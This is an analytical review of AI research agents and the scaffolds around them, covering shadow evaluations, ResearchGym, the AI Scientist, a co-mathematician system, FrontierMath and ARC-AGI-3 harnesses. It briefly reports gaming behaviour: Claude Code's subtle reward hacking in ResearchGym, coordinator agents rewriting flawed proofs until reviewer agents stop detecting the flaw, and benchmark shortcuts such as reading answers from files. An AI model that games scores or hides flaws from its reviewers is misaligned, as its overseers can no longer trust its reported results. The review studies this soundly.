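Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

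The first question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" and control it by changing the model's weights. The second concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about tabular data after reading some labelled rows. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from those rows. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

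Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could hand work to subagents and check its remaining time and money. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that was given only the finished PDF. The instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration, unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough. They gave no guidance on how to answer either question.

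The agents did all the engineering themselves. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a six-point scale, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the first ideas sensible and similar to their own early ones, but the problems came after that.

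The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, such as formal and cheerful, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measurement potentially circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of the same traits. He also noted that the results didn't extend to ten traits.

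The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests mostly on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial data, where it scored 0.76, but its score fell to 0.60 on real data, and guessing would give 0.5. Nguyen judged that the alarm repeated existing work.

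The agents' own AI reviewer had found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could have lowered the scores, but hand-picked traits and thin data would count against any paper. The sample of only two papers is a larger limitation.

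### Was the scaffold to blame?

OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions. The researchers' fix restarted the agent with only a short summary of the error, so the agent lost accumulated context. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run. The TabPFN paper got the lower score, but both agents failed in much the same ways.

Before the experiment, the researchers asked twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

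To check, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same limits on time and model spending. If the agent stopped with budget left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then set the agent to work again. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset with a natural shift, which the first agent had used only late and sparingly. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

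Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the rerun can't show which led to the better data. It does suggest that stopping early wasn't the main problem here, though it often was in PostTrainBench. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that Kirgis and colleagues cite, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, so some of its lead over GPT-5.4 may come from those prompts.

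The agents could already start again by giving a subagent a clean context with no record of the failed approach, but they rarely did. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold after some pilot runs. It made broad changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the basic problems.

These results do not rule out a better scaffold. The researchers put less work into the Codex version than into OpenClaw, and they did not try a purpose-built research system. Their task also required the agent to produce a paper, with no option to report that it had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the weak negative result.

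### Open-ended ideas with a fixed score

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) leaves the choice of method to the agent but still scores the result automatically. It uses the code from five prominent 2025 conference papers, with each paper's new method removed. The agent receives the data, the earlier methods (baselines) and the scoring scripts, and has to invent a method that beats the baselines. In one task, it has to find a better way to split materials-science text into tokens. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of them different datasets or settings.

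The main experiment used GPT-5 in a general ReAct agent with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 for model calls. The agent beat the best baseline on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs, and on average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

In the successful run, on explaining predictions from time series, the agent also beat the published method that the researchers had withheld, but only on the average of two measures. It scored 27% above the published method on one measure and 13% below it on the other, where it also fell below the baseline.

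The researchers then tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. They equalised web access, prompts and budgets between these two, with 24 hours and $20 each. The scores below are fractions of the published methods' results on the main sub-tasks:

| Set-up | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the ReAct agent, mean of three runs | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 in the ReAct agent, best of three runs | 0.76 | – |
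| GPT-5 with a hint about the published method | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 with a tool for parallel experiments | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

Codex did better than Claude Code, which also showed signs of subtle reward hacking (raising its score without doing the intended work). Claude Code produced no valid result on three of the five main sub-tasks. The comparison can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, because each scaffold ran a different model. It also provides little evidence about whether either agent can do new research. Claude Code's best score, 0.985, was on a task where the supplied baseline already scores about 0.99.

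The hint described the published method's main idea without any code. It often led to a working version, but never to one that beat the baselines. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out experiments was a bigger obstacle than finding ideas. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering but failed at judging their results. These agents had a newer model and 300 times as much money for model calls, so the main obstacle may have changed as models improved and budgets grew.

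The researchers gave GPT-5's best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. The tool for parallel experiments made things worse. In one run, the agent saw that the logs of three training jobs were still empty, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all.

Two purpose-built systems with tree search, ML-Master and AI Scientist-v2, also performed poorly on ResearchGym, although ML-Master had done very well on MLE-bench. Another team had adapted them to these tasks, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, search did not lead to good results even though the tasks had an evaluator that the systems could call.

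### The AI Scientist

AI Scientist-v2 is one version of a system that Lu, Lu and colleagues present in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) as a pipeline for the whole research process. The system proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots and analyses the data, and writes a paper. According to Lu and colleagues, it then carries out its own peer review.

People contributed more to the first version of The AI Scientist than to the second. According to Sakana AI, which built the system, the first version started from a code template, such as a simple program for training a small language model. The template fixed much of the experiment in advance. The second version works without templates and uses tree search.

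One of the two ways the developers judged the papers was with an automated reviewer. In the first version, it reached about 69% balanced accuracy, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good papers and on bad ones, so guessing gives 50%.

For the second test, the developers submitted three papers from AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The human reviewers did not know which papers came from the system. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. None of the three met the standard of the main conference.

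One acceptance out of three is weak evidence of reliable research ability. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time. Conference decisions are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

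The workshop result also cannot show how much the pipeline adds to its model, because no general agent using the same model submitted papers for comparison. Scripps AI Enablement reports that the system writes better papers when the underlying model is more capable, so the model's capability matters even inside a purpose-built scaffold.

### A workbench for mathematicians

Google's AI co-mathematician relies much more on its user. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, built it from standard Gemini models without any special training. A project normally runs like this:

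1. The user discusses the problem with a coordinator agent and approves a research question and a list of goals.
2. The coordinator opens a separate workstream for each goal, such as searching the literature or writing a program.
3. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which hands work to subagents for search, coding or proofs.
4. Several reviewer agents check the resulting report, and the workstream can't finish until all of them approve.
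5. If the work gets stuck, the coordinator asks the user for help.

The scaffold enforces some of these rules. For instance, a coding agent can't mark its program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts it.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. A group can be described by a list of generators and equations between them, and the question was whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any equation makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, and one of its reviewer agents found a gap. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he generalised and revised.

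Open-ended research usually lacks an evaluator, but in this case a user who knew the field acted as one. He recognised a valuable idea in a failed proof, whereas an automatic check would have detected only the failure. Zheng and colleagues report that other users found the system less helpful, so the successful cases may not be typical.

The reviewer agents can also fail. Sometimes a coordinator that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. At other times, the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each round.

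### FrontierMath Tier 4

Zheng and colleagues changed the system for a test without a user, so that it receives a problem, works alone and gives one final answer. Epoch AI ran this version on Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, describes them as questions that a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc.

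The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses. The developers never saw the problems, so they are unlikely to have fitted the scaffold to them.

The system had no access to the correct answers during the run, so it gained 29 points without an outside evaluator. It could still check its reasoning by looking up theorems, running code and having agents review the arguments. But the comparison isn't matched, because Epoch AI's standard scaffold gives a model Python and a limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. Some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

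Differences between general scaffolds may matter less. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in its web app, with search and code tools, and also six in Epoch AI's scaffold. The two attempts together solved eight, so the second attempt added two problems even though the scores were the same.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. That is about twice the co-mathematician's 48%, but the problems changed between the two tests. In June, Epoch AI had published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a reference answer was wrong, a system that found the right one got no credit. The co-mathematician's 48% on the old set may therefore be too low, but its answers would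 have to be regraded to know by how much.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. This access is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them. The jump to 97.6% is probably too large for corrections alone to explain, and the most likely main cause is a better model. Measuring how much the model contributed would require running both systems on the corrected set with the same budget.

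### Two Erdős problems or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An agent must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so grading doesn't require a known answer.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money and a different set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five:

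| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model scored two out of 68, or 3%, under the fixed budget, and only this score is comparable between models. The score of five out of 68 is a better guide to what the model can achieve when people spend freely on it. Reaching five cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The first two problems cost roughly $10,000 each, and the other three cost roughly $67,000 each.

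Most of the difference seems to come from larger budgets per attempt. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, while every solution to the other two cost less. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the benchmark run also produced a solution to problem 1. They had set the model's price too low, which let it spend over $500 per problem, and they later excluded the solution because its true cost was $405.

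A more elaborate general scaffold may not help much. Adamczewski and Bloom used an agent with subagents, persistent memory and access to 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor access to the papers had improved on the results of a basic ReAct agent.

Two people outside Epoch AI used GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first solution to another of its open problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's scaffold. These models evidently did not need a specialised search system to solve the problem.

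According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released. GPT-6 Astra's five solutions were therefore well short of what AI could do, but OpenAI produced its proofs with a different, unreleased model, so we can't tell from them how much Epoch AI's scaffold limited GPT-6 Astra.

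Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in a report on other OpenAI proofs. For example, the agents of Tsoukalas and colleagues proved nine statements. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these belong to seven Erdős problems, of which four were clearly resolved. Some of the others concerned only a variant or part of the original question.

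### What could a search optimise?

A search system for the two questions in the shadow evaluation would need a score to maximise, which an AI reviewer could supply. Suppose that one draft in 20 is good and that the reviewer is right about 69% of both good and bad drafts, which would match the balanced accuracy of The AI Scientist's first reviewer. It would correctly accept 3.5% of all drafts (0.05 × 0.69) and wrongly accept 29.5% (0.95 × 0.31). About one in ten accepted drafts would be good, and writing more drafts would not change that proportion.

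Better reviewers would help, and the ones Kirgis and colleagues used noticed serious faults. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether those reviewers recognise good work or reject everything. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and a system searching for a draft that tool would accept could have stopped at those. Repeated revision can also hide a flaw from the reviewer instead of removing it, as happened with the co-mathematician's agents.

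A search could instead maximise a technical measure, such as how reliably the TabPFN alarm detects a fall in accuracy. The agent had such a measure but calculated it mostly on artificial data, where the alarm looked much better than on real data. More search on the artificial data could have widened that gap. The agent first had to recognise that these data were a poor test, and it wouldn't have learned that from a higher score on them.

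Search also needs different ideas to choose from. In ResearchGym, more than 20 runs on one task produced methods with different names but the same basic approach. Such attempts are far from independent, so extra ones raise the chance of success much less than the pass@k formula suggests.

The lack of a search system is therefore a poor explanation for failures in open-ended research, although it is a good one for some low scores on tasks with a reliable evaluator. A scaffold could still help by making the agent pursue several different approaches, test each on real data before dropping it, and reserve part of its budget for the final experiments. Researchers could test this by running Opus 4.8 in such a scaffold and in a plain one, with the same budget and the same unpublished questions. The original authors could then grade the papers without knowing which scaffold had produced them.

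## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two official scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It tests how well an AI system learns in unfamiliar surroundings, not how well it does research. It is relevant here because its owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, in two scaffolds and published both results. The model scored at most 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

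The two scaffolds differ mainly in how much memory they give the model. Neither contains a strategy for the games or any tools beyond the moves.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. Each game shows a board of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses a key or clicks a cell and sees how the board changes, but gets no instructions or stated goal.

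*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player has to discover both this rule and the aim, which is to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

An agent's score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for first-time players who completed the level. Reasoning between actions doesn't count. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human number. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

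Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the last counts six times as much as the first, and an agent that completes only the first three can't score above 6/21, or 29%. A model whose scaffold makes it forget things during a long game can therefore lose a large part of the score.

A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

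### What the model can remember

The Standard harness sends the model the current board as text, along with earlier boards and the model's visible replies. It discards the model's private reasoning before each reply. The instructions tell the model that its reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes there. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest turns, and any notes in them are lost unless the model has repeated them in a later reply.

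One board takes 4,096 characters, so the history can hold at most about 42 boards. The public games have 183 levels, and Han and colleagues give a human reference of 17,135 actions for all of them, or about 94 per level. At that pace, the start of a level would often drop out of the history before the model reached the end.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each model's developer designed. It sends the model's private reasoning back to it with every request, in a form ARC Prize can't read. Like Codex, it also shortens long conversations by replacing the older part with a summary.

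### GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
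| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the Adapter's lead ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two between the Adapter results mean little.

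With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Adapter. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the lead probably comes from how the Adapter handles the rest of the history. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

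The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. It used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds.

### Facts that can't be looked up again

In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) used short artificial tasks to test why lost history matters. The model learns a fact early and needs it much later to choose one of ten options. It can look the fact up again in some tasks but not in others.

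With the full history, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 tasks that allowed a second look and all 200 that didn't. When the scaffold deleted old turns, the model still succeeded in all 200 tasks that allowed a second look, but in only 15 of the 200 that didn't, which is about what guessing would give. With old turns deleted, a small Anthropic model also succeeded in all 200 tasks that allowed a second look, but in none of the others. It did worse than chance on those because it declined to guess.

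Deleting old turns also made the tasks more expensive. Model providers charge less for a prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one, and removing the oldest turns changes the beginning. For gpt-6-luna, the shortened history used 10 to 16% fewer tokens but cost about three to four times as much. This may partly explain why Astra's runs in the Standard harness were so expensive.

Agents in tests such as PostTrainBench have an advantage here, because they can reopen a script or a training log.

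Lencevicius also tried to split the gap between the two official scaffolds into parts. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, changing one feature at a time:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the Standard harness | 9.2 |
| Summaries instead of deletion | 63.1 |
| Summaries, without the invitation to take notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter, which also keeps private reasoning | 71.8 |

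Replacing deletion with summaries closed 86% of the gap without sending any private reasoning back to the model. That percentage is very uncertain because each average comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the first set-up on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to help. The results fit what happened to Astra with reasoning switched off, but they can't show how much retained reasoning adds.

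### The launch policy and the Duke scaffold

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it tested models only in a minimal scaffold, and every model scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* says this policy is meant to measure the model's general intelligence instead of the human intelligence that went into a scaffold. With enough human instructions, a scaffold can raise scores on these games without making the model better at anything else.

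The report supports this with an experiment. Before the launch, researchers hired by ARC Prize built general scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tested the scaffolds on all the public games. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

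The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known environment and failure on an unfamiliar one. But TR87 isn't one of the three games the scaffolds targeted, and the researchers didn't have access to the full public set at the time. The scaffold apparently transferred to one new game and failed on another. This is evidence of uneven transfer, but not of the report's broader conclusion that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones.

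*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later scaffold from Duke. With Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, it averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better run where there were two. The system must have solved a good part of BP35, because the average could not be that high if any game scored below 35%. The 0% on BP35 in March may have reflected the limits of Opus 4.6 more than the limits of scaffolds.

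### Two settings and two sets of games

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating the official record of 7.8% set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model was tested only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

Five days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old turns instead of deleting them. ChatGPT and Codex use both settings. The model also produced a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI didn't report the effect of each setting separately.

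The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8%, but the 38.3% comes from the public games and the other two scores from the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold, so the settings roughly tripled its score, rather than raising it fivefold as the comparison with 7.8% suggests.

Opus 5 also did better on the public games, scoring 40.7% by Han and colleagues' calculation from ARC Prize's published results, again in the official scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol with its preferred settings scored slightly lower on the same games than Opus 5 did without equivalent settings. The difference is small enough that another run could reverse it, but these results don't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

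ARC Prize's descriptions of the two sets conflict. The technical report calls the private games significantly harder than the public ones, but the later testing policy calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones. The results for Sol and Opus 5 agree with the technical report.

### Nvidia's perfect score

In August, Nvidia announced a score of 100% for Opus 5 in its Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system, comparing it with a 30% baseline. The 100% is also a public-set result, so the public-set score of 40.7% is a better baseline, though it too comes from a different reasoning setting. Nvidia warns that the two scores don't measure how much its system contributed.

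Nvidia's researchers first used AVO to write faster GPU kernels. In one study, it ran for seven days and explored more than 500 ideas. AVO stores earlier attempts and results in a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. For ARC-AGI-3, Nvidia kept this agent and connected it to a new interface for the games. The agent completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, well under half the human reference.

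The same agent did both kinds of work, which is some evidence that AVO isn't specific to these games. The interface is less independent of them, because Nvidia took several of its design principles from VISTA, which Han and colleagues tested on the same 25 games. Neither system has a published score on the semi-private set.

A perfect score on the public games isn't strong evidence of general ability by itself. To make that point, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. AVO and VISTA work out the games by playing them, but only a test on unseen games could show how much their designs depend on the public ones.

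### General memory and game-specific engineering

VISTA shows how many different things a scaffold for these games can change. It stores every past image of the board and lets the model retrieve any of them, enlarge parts of them and keep notes. Han and colleagues added its components one at a time, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Added to the scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Official version, with boards as text | 13.3 |
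| Boards as images | 47.3 |
| More time and more actions | 51.7 |
| A continuous conversation with summaries | 65.8 |
| Two note files and advice on keeping a model of the game | 70.1 |
| Access to every past image | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0 |

Images produced the largest gain, but how much they help depends on the rest of the scaffold. When Han and colleagues replaced the images with text boards in the finished system, it scored about as well. An image takes about 308 tokens and a text board about 4,000, so images may have helped at first partly because more of the history fitted into the context. Access to past images added another 24 points, which agrees with Lencevicius's finding that forgetting does little harm when the model can look again.

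None of these components contains the rules of a particular game. Storing and retrieving past observations could help with many long tasks, while exact pixel colours are mainly useful for tasks on a screen. Han and colleagues also tried VISTA on three other sets of visual games and puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better with it than with minimal scaffolds.

PRO-LONG isolates the effect of memory more clearly. Fox and colleagues started with an ordinary coding agent, which could already run code and write its own notes. They added a prompt of about 30 lines and a file in which the scaffold records every board, action and result. The agent can search this file with code. In Codex, with GPT-5.5 and at most 500 actions per game, these additions raised the score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%, averaged over five runs.

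The comparison is well matched, and the agent without the log resembles those in compute-only tests. That agent could have saved every board itself, but it scored 17 points lower than the agent with the log. The log's benefit depended on the game. In one maze game with two linked blocks, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34% without it. In games where the current board largely shows what to do, both versions did well.

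WorldModeler, a scaffold made for ARC-AGI-3, gives the agent about 600 lines of instructions for writing and updating a simulation of each game. With GPT-5.5 and the same limit on actions, it scored 45.1% in one run. That is four points above PRO-LONG's average, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in that average, and WorldModeler used almost six times as many tokens. So for GPT-5.5, a general form of memory was enough to get most of the gain over the plain coding agent.

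PRO-LONG also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues gave agents five attempts at the same dungeon and let PRO-LONG keep its log between them. GPT-5.6's best attempt of the five scored 24.5% on average with the log and 13.5% without it. The log made only a modest difference on the first attempt.

The Provider Adapter result is the clearest evidence of transfer to unseen games, since ARC Prize itself measured Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's memory features are general settings that anyone using its models can turn on. Astra may have trained on similar games, a risk the technical report describes for models in general. But that would raise its score in both scaffolds, so it couldn't easily explain the gap between them.

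### Is a shared interface fair?

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness so that every model gets the same information through the same interface. Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad either. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, argues that if ordinary people can solve the games without special help, a general AI should be able to as well.

OpenAI objects that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available. Testing them through an interface that discards that reasoning measures how well they perform without it, which users of ChatGPT or Codex rarely need to know. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI on this point, because human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking before their last move.

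The Standard harness runs every model under the same conditions, which favour models that write good notes in their visible replies. It can fairly show which model plays best under those conditions. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with this harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, but we don't know how large Opus 5's lead would be with Anthropic's own memory features turned on.

The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses each company's own memory features. These differ, so a comparison between companies tests the features along with the models. With the Adapter, Astra also scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, so a better model could score only slightly higher on these games.

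Changing the shared interface could resolve part of this disagreement. Any scaffold can ask any company's model to summarise old turns, and Lencevicius's results suggest that this alone might recover much of what the Standard harness loses. Retaining private reasoning is harder to standardise, because each company stores it in its own format.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both scaffolds and labels each one. The labels help readers avoid comparing scores from different scaffolds, as many news reports did after Astra's launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points are the gap between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the gap between Astra's best scores in the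 two scaffolds.

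## Studies that vary model and scaffold separately

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much the scaffold mattered for that model, but not whether other models would have gained as much. Finding that out requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Few tests so far come close to this. PostTrainBench ran only three models in a second scaffold, and ResearchGym changed the model along with the scaffold when it compared Claude Code with Codex.

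### Splitting a score into parts

A crossed design lets researchers write each result as a sum:

score = overall average + model + scaffold + interaction + task + noise

The model term is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average, and the scaffold term is a scaffold's average score across all models minus the overall average. The task term reflects the task's difficulty. The interaction is the difference between the score of a particular model and scaffold pair and the sum of the overall average and the pair's two separate terms. Noise is the variation between runs with identical settings. Researchers can't separate noise from interaction using a single average for each pair, so they also need repeated runs or the results on individual tasks.

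Suppose two models in two scaffolds get these invented scores:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Average | 45 | 57 | 51 |

The elaborate scaffold averages 12 points more than the plain one, and Model B averages two points more than Model A. If these two effects simply added to the overall average of 51, Model A would score 56 in the elaborate scaffold (51 − 1 + 6). It scores 60, so the interaction for that pair is 4 points. Which model is better depends on the scaffold, since Model B scores higher in the plain one and Model A scores higher in the elaborate one.

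Researchers compare the terms by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall average. Here the model terms are 1 point in size, the scaffold terms 6 and the interactions 4, so the variance is 1 + 36 + 16 = 53. The model accounts for 2% of it, the scaffold for 68% and the interaction for 30%. The 2% is easy to misread, because picking the wrong model lowers the score by 10 points in the plain scaffold and by 6 in the elaborate one.

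The shares also depend on which models are tested. If Model B is replaced with a much weaker Model C that scores 10 and 20, the average gap between the scaffolds grows from 12 points to 15, but the scaffold's share of the variance falls from 68% to 15% because the two models' scores are much further apart.

### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper, with a README file but no instructions for running the code. The agent has to get the code working and answer questions about the results.

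In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark before comparing agents by going through the logs of strong agents. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions. Another 20 tasks allowed a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

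The researchers then ran three models in three scaffolds each. CORE-Agent is a scaffold built on an open-source library from Hugging Face.

| Model | Maker's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 94.9% | – | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 84.6% | – |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent, a gap of 44 points. The smaller gaps are less certain, since one task is worth 2.6 points and each figure comes from a single run. The Claude models' reasoning settings also differed between scaffolds. For example, Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in Claude Code and OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent.

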